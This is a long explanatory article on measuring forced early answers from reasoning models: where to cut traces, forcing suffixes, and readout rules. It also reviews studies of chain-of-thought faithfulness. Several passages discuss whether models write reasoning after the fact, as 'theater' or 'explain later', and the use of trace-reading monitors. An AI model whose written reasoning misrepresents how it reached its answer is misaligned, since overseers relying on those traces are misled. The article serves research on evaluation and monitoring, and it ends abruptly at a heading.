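# How prompt design changes forced early answers in reasoning models

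## What is a forced early answer, and what choices go into obtaining one?

A forced early answer is the answer a language model gives when a researcher cuts off its written reasoning partway and makes it answer at once. The researcher takes reasoning the model has already produced, keeps only the first part, adds a few words or markers that prompt an answer, and records the model's response. Repeating this at many points along the same piece of reasoning yields a series of answers. Researchers use such series to test whether written reasoning affects a model's answers, and to estimate how much of the reasoning a system could skip to save computation.

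However, the added words and markers are part of the model's input, so they can change the answer too. The answer can also depend on where the reasoning is cut off, the required answer format, and the rule for picking an answer from the model's output.

### Tokens, templates and reasoning traces

A language model works on *tokens*: words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given any sequence of tokens, it calculates a score, or *logit*, for every token that might come next. A function named softmax turns the logits into *next-token probabilities*, which sum to one:

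p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the *temperature*, which the user sets. To write text, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a lower temperature makes it draw the most probable token more often.

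A chat model also continues the text it is given. Its conversation is one string of tokens, with special markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The *chat template* is the developer's rule for placing those markers. Forced answers are possible because the model has no separate record of who wrote what. A researcher who assembles the string by hand can put any text in the assistant's turn, and the model will continue from there.

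A *reasoning model* is a language model that developers train, through reinforcement learning, to write out its working before its final answer. This working is the *reasoning trace*. According to *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026), the training rewards depend on the format of the output as well as the correctness of the final answer, so the model learns to keep its reasoning inside a marked block. Alibaba's Qwen3 models enclose this block in a pair of tags, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models put the reasoning in an "analysis" channel and the answer in a "final" channel. In both cases, the *end-of-thinking token* is the token, or short run of tokens, at which the reasoning stops and the answer starts. Everything the model generates after it is the *answering phase*. The trace can be much longer than the answer. In one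 example from the paper, a question about the density of exoplanets, Qwen3-4B produces a trace of 7,639 tokens and a final answer of one letter.

### From chains of thought to marked blocks

The method goes back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested whether a model's written reasoning is post-hoc, meaning produced after its conclusion is already certain. They used a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters, which was not a reasoning model in the present sense. They gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions with the cue "Let's think step by step", and sampled 100 chains of thought per question at temperature 0.8. A chain of thought is reasoning that appears in the assistant's visible reply because the prompt invites it. The chains averaged four sentences, and 89 per cent had between three and six.

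Lanham and colleagues then used a program to split each chain into sentences, and built a truncated version for every possible cut: no sentences, the first, the first two, and so on. Each version replaced the full chain in the assistant's turn. They then added a human turn with the question "Given all of the above, what's the single, most likely answer?", followed by the start of a reply, "The single, most likely answer is". They took the next-token probability of each answer choice at the end of this text, and measured how often a truncated chain led to the same answer as the complete one. If further sentences no longer change the answer, they argued, the model probably produced those sentences after the conclusion was inevitable.

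In that set-up, nothing inside the assistant's text separated reasoning from answer. The researcher ended a turn and asked a question, as ordinarily happens in a conversation. A reasoning model's partial reasoning sits inside a block that the model would normally close itself, so the researcher has to either close the block from outside or move the text somewhere else. Closing the block imitates what precedes an answer in training, but the model can go on reasoning in the answering phase. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found this failure in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* and named it *spurious termination*.

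Reasoning traces have also become longer, so researchers have to choose where to cut them. A chain of four sentences has five places to cut, counting the cut that leaves no reasoning, and a researcher can try them all. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026), correct traces from four reasoning models on the competition problems of the MATH-500 benchmark averaged between 21 and 62 steps, and a step is often several sentences.

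### The forced answer as a function

The procedure has a compact form. Write q for the question with its instructions, r₁…rₖ for the part of the trace that remains after a cut at position k, s for everything that the researcher adds after it, F for the set of answers that count, and D for the rule that picks one. The forced answer at position k is then

A(k) = D( p( · | q, r₁…rₖ, s ), F )

The model uses the question, the partial trace and the added text to assign probabilities to what comes next. The rule D then turns those probabilities into an answer of the permitted form. The position k is the *truncation point*, which researchers give in tokens, in sentences or as a percentage of the trace. The text r₁…rₖ is the *prefix*. The added text s is the *forcing suffix*, which includes the end-of-thinking token and any opening words of the answer that the researcher supplies. The whole procedure,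 from prefix to recorded answer, is a *readout*.

The question stays the same along a trace, which leaves the researcher five design choices: the truncation point, the wording of the request, the treatment of the thinking block, the answer format and the decoding rule. The wording and the treatment of the thinking block are both part of s, but they can vary separately. A researcher can close the block without explanation or ask for an answer without closing it.

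There are two main kinds of readout. A *candidate-logit readout* compares the probabilities of the permitted answer tokens, usually the letters of a multiple-choice question, at one position, and generates little or no text. A *generated-answer readout* lets the model write an answer and then extracts it from the text.

With the first kind, the options' probabilities are sometimes rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose that after some prefix the next-token probabilities of the options A, B, C and D are 0.02, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.01. Their sum, 0.43, is the *valid-option mass*, and the remaining 0.57 belongs to tokens that are not answers. Dividing each option's probability by 0.43 keeps the ranking but raises B to about 0.70, which suggests much more confidence in B than the model's full distribution does. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), which uses forced answers on four-option questions, applies the softmax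 to the four answer logits alone, which is equivalent to this rescaling. Ballon and colleagues keep the raw probabilities and report the mass outside the options separately.

### One prompt, taken apart

Take a short arithmetic question: a box holds 12 pencils, a school buys 7 boxes and gives away 15 pencils, and the model must find how many remain. Suppose that the model's full trace runs as follows:

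> Each box holds 12 pencils, so 7 boxes hold 84 pencils. The school gives away 15, and 84 − 15 = 69. Let me check that: 69 + 15 = 84, and 84 ÷ 7 = 12. So the answer is 69.

The last sentence is an *answer statement*, text inside the trace that names a candidate answer. The table shows a complete forced-answer prompt, with this trace cut after its first sentence. Italic text stands for the template's special markers.

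| Part of the prompt | Content | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Question, with instructions | *Marker that opens the user's turn.* A box holds 12 pencils. A school buys 7 boxes and gives away 15 pencils. How many pencils are left? Put the final answer in a box. *Marker that closes the turn.* | Answer format: a number in a box |
| Prefix | *Markers that open the assistant's turn and the thinking block.* Each box holds 12 pencils, so 7 boxes hold 84 pencils. | Truncation point: after sentence 1 of 4 |
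| Forcing suffix, first part | I have to answer now. | Wording of the request |
| Forcing suffix, second part | *End-of-thinking token.* | Treatment of the thinking block: closed from outside |
| Forcing suffix, third part | The final answer is `\boxed{` | Wording again, and answer format |
| After the prompt ends | The model writes greedily for at most 64 tokens, and a program keeps whatever stands before the first closing brace. | Decoding rule |

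At this cut the prefix contains 84 but not 69. A model that outputs 69 has done the subtraction after the end of the prefix and before the first digit of its answer. A model that outputs 84 may have copied the most recent number because the open box has to be filled with one. If the cut comes one sentence later, the prefix already contains 69, and the model can answer correctly without subtracting. The recorded series would be "69, 69, 69, 69" for the model that subtracted and "84, 69, 69, 69" for the model that output 84, but a reader can't tell from either series which answers were calculated and which were copied.

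Researchers also use alternatives to every entry in the right-hand column. A cut at a percentage of the tokens can fall anywhere, even inside a number. One gpt-oss prompt shown by Ballon and colleagues breaks off after the first digit of a density of 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre. *Concise-9B* (2026), a study of surplus reasoning, takes readouts every 2,048 tokens, so neighbouring readouts may be many sentences apart.

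*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes two procedures that differ in how the researcher requests the answer and handles the thinking block. In the first, the researcher inserts the partial reasoning as the model's own thinking, closes the block, starts the answer with the stub "Answer:", and counts the first option letter that appears within four tokens. In the second, the researcher opens a new chat request with thinking switched off, pastes in the partial reasoning as quoted material, and asks for the best answer now and a confidence figure, in at most 48 tokens. The model receives the same partial reasoning both times, but the second procedure presents it as a document to assess instead of placing it where the model's own reasoning normally goes.

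A forced answer can be something other than a letter or number. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, applied the method to four kinds of task, and for each chose a suffix that stops right where the answer should begin. For multiple-choice questions, the suffix is the beginning of a small data record with an empty answer field. For numeric questions, it is an open box. When the model has to select a software tool, the suffix runs up to the tool's name, and when it has to search for a document, up to the text of the search query.

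### Four published recipes

| | Lanham and colleagues | Ballon and colleagues | Datta and colleagues | Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Eight multiple-choice sets | Multiple choice: GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice, numeric answers, search queries, tool selection | Mathematics: GSM8K, MATH-500 |
| Truncation points | After every sentence, starting from an empty chain | Every tenth of the trace's tokens, from 0 to 100 per cent | After every sentence, starting from an empty trace | After every step, starting from the first; about 30 evenly spaced points in longer traces |
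| Wording of the request | A direct question in a new human turn | Qwen3: a sentence about the user's limited time; gpt-oss: none | None beyond the opening of the answer | "The final answer is" |
| Thinking block | None exists; the assistant's turn ends | Closed by the end-of-thinking token, or by a switch to the final channel | Closed by the end-of-thinking token | Closed by the end-of-thinking token |
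| Answer format | One of the listed choices | A single capital letter | Letter, one-token number, tool name or free-text query | Content of a box |
| Decoding rule | Next-token probability of each choice | Raw next-token probabilities; the most probable letter is the answer | Most probable option or token for multiple choice and numbers; sampling at temperature 0.6 for queries | Temperature 0, at most 64 tokens, text up to the first closing brace |

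Ballon and colleagues took the limited-time sentence in the table's second column, which begins "Considering the limited time by the user", from the Qwen3 technical report. They also ran a version for Qwen3 that closes the thinking block without adding any text. For the zero point, they gave the model an empty thinking block, so even the answer without reasoning comes after a closing marker.

Zhai and colleagues divide the trace into steps by starting a new one at a blank line or at a word such as "Wait" or "Therefore", and they join fragments under 12 words to the previous step. In a second version of the experiment, they gave the same prefixes to another model, gpt-4o-mini, which answered from the partial reasoning. Its answers are informative about the text of the prefix, but they are not forced answers from the model that wrote the trace.

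The decoding cell for Datta and colleagues combines a temperature of 0.6, which they report for forced completions in general, with the most probable option or token, which they record for multiple-choice and numeric tasks. The two are compatible because temperature divides all logits by the same positive number, which leaves their order unchanged. Temperature does matter for the search queries, which the model writes out in full. These queries also require a rule for when two of them count as the same answer. Datta and colleagues convert each query into a vector and treat two as equal when their cosine similarity, which measures how closely the vectors point the same way, is at least 0.9.

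The methods also differ in what they compare a forced answer with. Zhai and colleagues compare it with the correct solution, and they examine only traces that ended correctly. Lanham and colleagues compare it with the answer the model gives to the same closing question after the complete chain. Ballon and colleagues compare it with a "final response" that they also elicit, by appending the same suffix to the full trace. This response may differ from the answer the model wrote when it originally finished the trace.

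### An available answer and a decision

A forced answer measures availability, meaning which answer the model produces given a particular question, prefix and readout. For some purposes, that is enough. An engineer who wants to stop a model early and collect an answer will do exactly what the experimenter did, so the experiment tests that use directly. *Concise-9B* defines "slack" in this practical sense, as the thinking that follows the first readout that matches the trace's final answer and is followed only by readouts that also match. If the system had stopped at that readout and forced an answer, it would have returned the same final answer.

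A forced answer alone does not support claims about what the model would do undisturbed. Without the interruption after the first sentence about pencils, the model would have written the second sentence, not an answer, so there is no unprompted answer at that point for the forced one to reveal. Ballon and colleagues test the two situations separately when they give one model's prefix to another. In one condition the second model must answer immediately, and in the other it may continue reasoning first. They draw conclusions only about how inserted text affects the output distribution, and leave open whether the trace reflects the process by which the model reaches its answer.

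A forced answer does not show when the model decided either, although the field's vocabulary often suggests that it does. Datta and colleagues put "decide" in their title and describe later tokens as possible "post-decision explanation". *Concise-9B* describes a model that settles on an answer and keeps checking it. But an early forced answer can match the final one for reasons that involve no decision. The question may be so easy that the answer was available before any reasoning. With four options, a uniform guess matches one time in four. The model may also work out the answer only when it is forced to give one. *Reasoning Theater* notes that the forced answer can draw on the model's internal activations from all the preceding text, and that the model performs a few more passes of computation before it answers.

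The readout also doesn't allow for having no answer yet, because a softmax over four letters always gives one of them the highest probability. *Reasoning Theater* compares forced answers with a monitor, a language model that reads the partial trace and predicts the final answer. Unlike the readout, the monitor may return "N/A" when the prefix is insufficient.

Persistence is better evidence than a single match. If the forced answer is 69 at each of forty successive cuts, guessing is a poor explanation, and the later text evidently did not change what the model would output under that readout. Even a persistent answer falls short of a decision in the usual sense, though, if later reasoning could still overturn it. In the pencil trace, the third sentence is a check. It confirmed the answer, but a failed check might have overturned it. Zhai and colleagues similarly note that their measure captures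 whether the model still needs a step to reach the correct answer, not whether it generated the step in vain. Lanham and colleagues had already identified the underlying difficulty in 2023: they had no separate access to the model's internal reasoning against which to test the behavioural results.

Comparing forced answers along a single trace doesn't require a full theory of decisions, but it does require the readout to behave the same way at every position. A suffix that favours the first option equally at every position shifts the whole curve but leaves its shape mostly intact. If the suffix favours that option strongly after a short prefix and weakly after a long one, the answers will change along the trace even where the reasoning contributed nothing. This is a *position-dependent bias*, and any of the five choices could introduce one.

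## How does the place where the trace is cut change the answer?

Researchers usually cut the trace at one of four places: after a fixed number of tokens, at a percentage of its length, at the end of a sentence or paragraph, or at a transition word such as "Wait". Each method keeps one property of the prefix the same across traces and lets the others vary.

| Where the cut falls | What stays equal across traces | What varies | Usable while the model is still writing? |
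|---|---|---|---|
| After a fixed number of tokens | The amount of text in the prefix | The share of the trace it covers; whether the last sentence is complete | Yes |
| At a percentage of the length | The share of the trace | The amount of text; whether the last sentence is complete | No |
| At the end of a sentence or paragraph | The last sentence is complete | The amount of text and the share of the trace | Yes |
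| At a transition word | The prefix ends just before the text turns or draws a conclusion | The amount of text, the share of the trace and the number of cuts | Yes |

### Token counts and percentages

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, cut traces from Qwen3 and gpt-oss models at fixed token counts. In one test on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question, Qwen3-14B got 50.4 per cent right with no reasoning. It got 60.0, 70.8 and 76.6 per cent at limits of 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, and 76.8 per cent with complete traces. Many traces finished before the later limits, and for those Carlon and colleagues kept the model's ordinary answer.

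The same number of tokens can cover very different shares of two models' traces. Qwen3-4B wrote 7,639 tokens on the earlier exoplanet question, so a 512-token prefix covers less than 7 per cent of that trace. gpt-oss-20b's trace on the same question was well under a page long, and 512 tokens would probably cover more than half of it. The two families also divide text into tokens differently, so Carlon and colleagues treat comparisons of token positions between families as descriptive only.

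A percentage puts all traces on one scale from 0 to 100, which makes averages easy to plot. To cut at d per cent, Ballon and colleagues keep the first ⌈(d/100) · L⌉ tokens, where L is the length of the complete trace and the brackets mean rounding up. For the 7,639-token trace, the 10 per cent prefix has 764 tokens. But L is unknown until the model has closed the trace, so a program counting tokens as the model writes them can't determine whether token 764 is 10 per cent or 90 per cent of the way through.

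A percentage curve can show the same forced answer as early or late, depending on how much the model writes after the cut. Suppose a model has written 1,000 tokens, and a researcher samples two continuations from that point. One trace ends at 1,250 tokens and the other at 4,000, so the curve places the 1,000-token cut at 80 per cent of the first trace and 25 per cent of the second. The forced answer has the same distribution in both cases, because the question, prefix and forcing suffix are identical.

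Length limits are a smaller complication. Ballon and colleagues stopped generation at 28,000 tokens for Qwen3 and 126,000 for gpt-oss. For any trace that reached the limit, "100 per cent" marks where the program stopped the model, which may be in the middle of a calculation.

### Cuts in the middle of a sentence

Cutting a trace at a set token count or percentage can stop it mid-sentence. In the exoplanet example, Qwen3-4B's 10 per cent prefix breaks off at "However, the density would still be", and the forcing suffix then begins a new sentence about the user's limited time. Unlike a prefix that ends at a full stop, this one lacks the rest of the thought and ends in a way the model rarely would just before closing its own reasoning.

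Cutting by tokens can also change the tokens the model receives. Ballon and colleagues convert the prefix back into text before giving it to the model. If the cut falls inside a word, the tokenizer may split the fragment differently the second time. Carlon and colleagues avoid this in their main experiments by storing the ID of each generated token and reusing those IDs.

A researcher could test whether breaking off mid-sentence affects the answer by forcing an answer at three points: the end of the previous sentence, the break, and the end of the interrupted sentence. If the broken prefix gives the same answer as either complete one, the content of the prefix is enough to explain the result. If its answer differs from both, the break itself is the more likely cause. Ballon and colleagues did not make this comparison, so their results can't separate the effect of the break from the effect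 of the content.

The question matters most at the ends of their curves. At 0 per cent there is no sentence to break, and at 100 per cent the trace normally ends where the model stopped, but any cut in between can fall mid-sentence. The step from 90 to 100 per cent therefore adds the last tenth of the reasoning and also replaces a possibly broken ending with a natural one. If broken endings disturb the answer, the last tenth of the reasoning will look more important than it is.

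### Sentence ends and transition words

Lanham et al. and Datta et al. cut the trace after every sentence, which avoids broken endings. A sentence cut also keeps a statement such as "So the answer is 69" whole or leaves it out entirely, whereas a token cut can fall inside it and lose the number.

Cuts at transition words are more selective. The list that Zhai and colleagues use includes "So", "Let me", "Wait" and "Therefore", which serve different functions. A cut before "So" can remove a conclusion that the previous sentences led up to, while a cut before "Wait" can keep a candidate answer but remove the doubt about it. In both places, moving the cut slightly is likely to add or remove a candidate.

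When a trace is split at transition words and fragments under 12 words are joined to the previous step, "So the answer is 69" never forms its own step. In the pencil trace from the previous section, the first transition word is the "Let me" that opens the check. The first step therefore includes "84 − 15 = 69", and the earliest forced answer comes after the model has done the whole calculation.

In one of their main results, Zhai and colleagues found that the first step was enough for a correct forced answer in at least half of the correct traces, for six of their eight combinations of model and benchmark. A first step may restate the question or, as in the pencils example, solve it completely. They also made their first cut after the first step, so their results can't distinguish a question that needed one step from a question that needed none.

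Measuring the trace in words instead of steps changes the result little. For each correct trace, Zhai and colleagues calculated the share that comes after the first prefix with a correct forced answer. For DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, this share was 77.8 per cent of the steps and 73.0 per cent of the words. For DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, and for QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-7B on both benchmarks, the two figures differ by less than two percentage points. But both figures use the same cuts, so their agreement doesn't show that cutting elsewhere would give the same result.

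### Accuracy, probability and changes of answer by decile

The most detailed curves for percentage cuts come from Ballon and colleagues, who forced an answer at every tenth of the trace, or *decile*. They tested five models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions with four options each) and MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions). They generated three traces per question and measured three things at each decile. Accuracy is the share of forced answers that are correct. The probability on the eventual answer is the probability the model gives to the letter it will choose at 100 per cent of the trace. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the forced answer differs from the one a decile earlier.

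The table gives accuracy at the two ends of the trace and the other two measures at 100 per cent. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with the full trace | Probability on the eventual answer, full trace | Answers that changed between 90 and 100 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: Qwen3-4B | 30.8 | 54.4 | 95.0 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.8 | 49.0 | 73.3 | 28.3 |
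| Qwen3-14B | 38.4 | 62.5 | 98.6 | 12.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.6 | 65.7 | 99.9 | 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42.3 | 73.1 | 100.0 | 30.0 |
| MMLU-Pro: Qwen3-4B | 40.4 | 69.7 | 93.8 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1 | 61.1 | 73.6 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.4 | 76.6 | 97.5 | 6.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5 | 74.6 | 99.8 | 12.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.4 | 79.4 | 99.9 | 13.4 |

Accuracy rises for every model as the cut moves later in the trace, most steeply between 60 and 100 per cent. However, Qwen3-8B's accuracy falls at the very end because of its formatting, which a later section explains. The probability of the eventual answer also rises overall. The flip rate generally falls on MMLU-Pro, but on GPQA Diamond it stays roughly level except at 10 and 100 per cent.

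Longer prefixes don't help on every question. Models answered between 7 and 11 per cent of GPQA Diamond questions correctly without reasoning but incorrectly after the full trace. On MMLU-Pro the figure was 4 to 5 per cent.

The last column shows a surprisingly high figure for gpt-oss-120b, which still changed its forced answer on 30 per cent of GPQA Diamond questions after nine tenths of the trace. The model may reach its conclusion late, or cutting the trace mid-sentence may disturb its answer in a way that the complete trace does not. Another possible explanation is that the final answer usually appears in the last tenth. Qwen3-4B's exoplanet trace, for example, ends with "the answer is option c, which is D".

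The probabilities are consistent with the explanation based on answer statements. When the trace was cut at early deciles, the models gave their correct answers a higher probability than their wrong ones, by 5 to 15 points on GPQA Diamond and 10 to 30 on MMLU-Pro. With the full trace, the difference was close to zero for every model except Qwen3-8B. A model that takes its answer from the end of the trace would be almost certain whether the answer was right or wrong, because the answer is stated just as plainly in a wrong trace as in a correct one. A model that had reasoned its way to a firm but wrong conclusion would also be almost certain, so the probabilities don't prove the explanation.

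### How one sentence can change the answer

The exoplanet question shows how an answer statement can matter even after the model has solved the problem. The question describes four planets, labelled a to d, and asks which is densest. The answer choices list the planets in a different order: A is planet d, B is planet a, C is planet b and D is planet c. Planet c is the densest, so the correct choice is D.

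About two-thirds of the way through its trace, gpt-oss-20b has finished the physics and writes "Thus c highest". It then copies out the list of choices and writes "So the correct answer is D?", followed by "Wait" and a check of the list. Ballon and colleagues print this trace without forced answers at these points, so the last two columns below show what two imagined models would do.

| The prefix ends after | Model that copies the candidate named in the trace | Model that matches the planet to its choice |
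|---|---|---|
| "Thus c highest." | C | D |
| The copied list of choices | C | D |
| "So the correct answer is D?" | D | D |

The cut moves by one sentence between the last two rows. The added sentence contains no new physics, only the letter, yet the copying model's recorded answer changes from wrong to right. On an accuracy curve, this would look like a gain from reasoning. The other model's answer doesn't change.

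The cutting method determines which of these answers a study records. Cuts after every sentence produce both C and D. Zhai and colleagues' rule would join the six-word sentence about D to the text before it and cut at "Wait", which would produce only D. A cut at a decile could fall on either side, depending on the trace's length.

### Do models follow the reasoning or the stated answer?

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) tested how strongly models rely on stated answers. Garcia gave models GSM8K questions with written solutions that end in a line such as "The answer is 24", and asked for the final answer. To see which part of a solution mattered, Garcia altered one third of it at a time, for example by swapping plus and minus signs or raising numbers by one.

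Qwen 2.5-3B, a chat model with about three billion parameters, answered 97 per cent of questions correctly when given the intact solution and 6 per cent when given no solution. Altering the first or middle third of the solution did not reduce accuracy, but altering the last third reduced it to 21 per cent. Garcia then removed the answer line from 300 solutions and repeated the test, and altering the last third reduced accuracy only from 96 to 92 per cent.

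The last third contains both calculations and the answer line, so the first test alone can't show which the model used. The second test indicates that it mostly used the answer line. The sample size is unclear, because Garcia says he compared 300 matched questions, but his tables give the accuracies behind the 76-point fall for a set of 100.

Garcia separated the two influences more cleanly in a further experiment that combined correct or altered reasoning with a correct or wrong answer line. It used 300 questions per combination for Qwen 2.5-3B and 150 for Qwen3-8B.

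| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B, correct answers | Qwen3-8B, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Altered | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Altered | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

Bad reasoning made almost no difference when the answer line was correct, but good reasoning raised accuracy by 38 points for the smaller model and about 31 for the larger when the answer line was wrong. So the models used the reasoning, but they followed the answer line more often than not when the two conflicted.

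Adding answer lines had the opposite effect to removing them. Garcia tested Qwen 2.5-3B on 60 artificial solutions that had no answer line, and it scored 17 per cent. Adding a correct answer line raised its accuracy to 57 per cent. Adding a wrong one reduced its accuracy to zero, and the model gave that wrong answer in 62 per cent of cases.

The position of the statement also mattered. Qwen 2.5-7B adopted a wrong answer on 59 of 100 questions when it appeared at the end of the solution, but on only 2 when Garcia moved it to a heading above the question. This suggests that a candidate named just before the cut influences a forced answer more than a candidate named thousands of tokens earlier does. Replacing the wrong answer with an uninformative closing sentence produced no such errors in 100 trials, so the end position has little effect unless an answer appears there.

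### What this means for reasoning models

Garcia's experiments test how models use supplied solutions, whereas a forced answer normally uses the model's own unfinished trace, inside its thinking block. One experiment comes closer to this. Qwen 2.5-3B wrote its own solutions, and Garcia added a line with a wrong answer to each of the 147 correct ones. The model followed that line in 69 per cent of cases, about as often as with supplied solutions. However, Qwen 2.5-3B is an ordinary chat model, and its solutions are short.

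Only three of Garcia's ten models are reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and R1-Distill-7B, which was trained on traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Their results are mixed. On 100 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, altering the last third of the solution reduced R1-Distill-7B's accuracy from 69 to 6 per cent. When the solution had no boxed answer at the end, the same change reduced accuracy only from 54 to 51 per cent. Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on answered all 100 GSM8K questions correctly whichever third Garcia altered. A thinking model can redo the calculation before it answers, so it may not be as robust when forced to answer without thinking further.

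The effect weakens in larger models. In one version of the test, the trace contained correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer line. Qwen 2.5 models gave that wrong answer in 59 per cent of cases at 7 billion parameters, 6 per cent at 14 billion and 1 per cent at 32 billion. In a version with a stronger wrong statement, the rate fell from 73 per cent for Qwen3-8B to 48 per cent for Qwen3-14B.

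Models of the same size also differed, so size isn't the only factor. R1-Distill-7B adopted the wrong answer in 98 per cent of cases under the first version, compared with 59 per cent for Qwen 2.5-7B. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter chat model from Microsoft, did so in 30 per cent, five times the rate for Qwen 2.5-14B. Garcia tested no reasoning model above 14 billion parameters, so extending the trend to models such as gpt-oss-120b would be a guess.

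Evidence on larger reasoning models comes from a different kind of experiment. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) altered traces of arithmetic problems that DeepSeek-R1 had solved, changing one or more digits of the results stated at the ends of its calculations. They pasted each altered trace into a new prompt after the words "Below is your previous thought" and let several models work on the problem again. In one multiplication, they changed a single digit of a 15-digit product. The model's intermediate steps were correct, but it got only that digit wrong in the last addition and arrived at the altered product.

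Cui and colleagues score each case as

r = D_T / (2D_T − D_C)

where D_T is the number of altered digits and D_C is the number of them that reappear in the model's answer. The score is 0.5 if none reappear and 1 if all do. On word problems with one altered digit, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao averaged 1.00, OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.67, and o3-mini averaged 0.50. DeepSeek-R1's score fell to 0.83 when the prompt described the earlier thinking as wrong. It fell to 0.50 when the researchers also began the model's reply with a sentence rejecting that thinking.

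The experiment used only six word problems, so its ranking of the models means little. It also didn't force answers, since the altered trace was in the user's message and the models could reason afresh. Some models still adopted a wrong stated result, which is more striking because they could have recalculated it.

Ballon and colleagues gave one model's prefixes to another, usually larger, model, which allows a more direct comparison between answering at once and reasoning further. They used only prefixes that had led the first model to a wrong forced answer. On GPQA Diamond, when the second model had to answer immediately, it repeated the first model's wrong answer 28 to 51 per cent of the time after a 20 per cent prefix, depending on the pair of models, and 50 to 66 per cent of the time after an 80 per cent prefix. When it could reason further first, the ranges fell to 15 to 33 per cent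 and 30 to 57 per cent respectively. The second model thus repeated wrong answers more often when the trace was cut later and when it had to answer immediately. Either a stated candidate answer or a persuasive but faulty argument in the prefix could produce this pattern.

### Replacing the prefix with other text of the same length

Ballon and colleagues tested whether forced answers depend on the content of a trace or only on the amount of text in the prompt. They replaced each prefix with other text of the same number of tokens, using random tokens from the model's vocabulary, the start of a trace for another question, or the original prefix's tokens in shuffled order. The table shows how accuracy at full length differed from accuracy without reasoning, across all five models and both benchmarks.

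| Text in place of the prefix | What remains of the original | Explanation under test | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Length | More text helps, whatever it contains | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Another question's trace | Length and the general form of reasoning | Text that looks like reasoning helps | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The same tokens, shuffled | Length and vocabulary | The right words and numbers help in any order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
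| The original trace | Everything | | +18.1 to +33.1 |

The test with random tokens rules out length as the main cause of the gain. The test with another question's trace rules out the style of reasoning, since that trace has the usual steps, equations and expressions of doubt. Shuffling the words leaves part of the gain, so the vocabulary alone carries some information, but most of it depends on word order.

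Carlon and colleagues ran the same three controls at fixed token counts with Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. Replacing the original prefix with another question's trace reduced accuracy by 17.8 points for Qwen3-14B and 18.1 points for gpt-oss-20b. Random and shuffled tokens reduced it by less. These results agree with the earlier finding, which therefore doesn't depend on cutting the trace at percentages of its length.

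None of these controls rules out copying. Replacing the trace with random tokens or another question's trace removes the statement of the correct answer along with the reasoning. Shuffling keeps the letter D in the text but destroys the sentence that presents it as the answer. A model that only found and repeated the stated answer would also do well with the original trace and badly with all three replacements. Carlon and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements still include answers stated inside the reasoning.

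Results from replacing the trace with one for another question suggest that the model copies some answers from the trace. On MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy was 42.5 per cent without any reasoning and about 24 per cent with another question's trace. Such a trace may name a letter, and a model that repeats that letter will usually be wrong. Irrelevant text could also distract the model, but random tokens of the same length lowered its accuracy by only one percentage point.

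To control for copying, a researcher could delete every sentence in the prefix that names a candidate answer, or replace the named letter with another, then force an answer at the same cut. The rest of the reasoning would stay in place. This would apply Garcia's design to a reasoning model's own trace. If accuracy stayed high after the deletions, the model must have used the remaining reasoning. If the forced answer changed to match the new letter, the curve would mostly show when the trace first names its answer.

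There is evidence that copying can't explain every early answer. Garcia also stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after each step of its own solutions to 200 GSM8K problems and asked for the answer. Accuracy was 2 per cent after the first step, 14 per cent after the second, 27 per cent after the third and 56 per cent with the full solution. When he instead gave a model progressively more of a correct reference solution, accuracy reached 77 per cent after four steps and 99 per cent with the full solution. Some of these gains may come from intermediate results that happen to equal the final answer, but the gradual rise would be hard to explain if the model relied only on a closing answer line.

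For reasoning models, Zhai and colleagues' comparison with gpt-4o-mini is more informative, since another model should be able to copy a plainly stated answer. On GSM8K, Qwen3-30B-Thinking could still give a correct forced answer with, on average, the last 90.6 per cent of its steps removed. When gpt-4o-mini read Qwen's steps instead, the figure was only 33.5 per cent. Many of Qwen's early answers therefore probably came from its own calculation or its knowledge of similar problems, although the different prompts for the two models may account for part of the gap. For DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, the figures were much closer, at 69.0 and 58.2 per cent, so most of what the model needed was in text that another model could also use, either as a stated answer or as reasoning.

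## Does the wording of the request to answer now matter?

Rewording the request, unlike moving the cut, leaves the text the model has already written unchanged, so a researcher can try several forcing suffixes on the same prefix and attribute any change in the answer to the suffix. Three studies made this comparison and found little or no difference in average results. However, one of them used only complete traces, where the answer is usually settled, and an average doesn't show how many individual answers changed. An instruction that the model receives before it starts reasoning is a separate matter, because it changes the trace as well as the request.

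### What different suffixes add to the prompt

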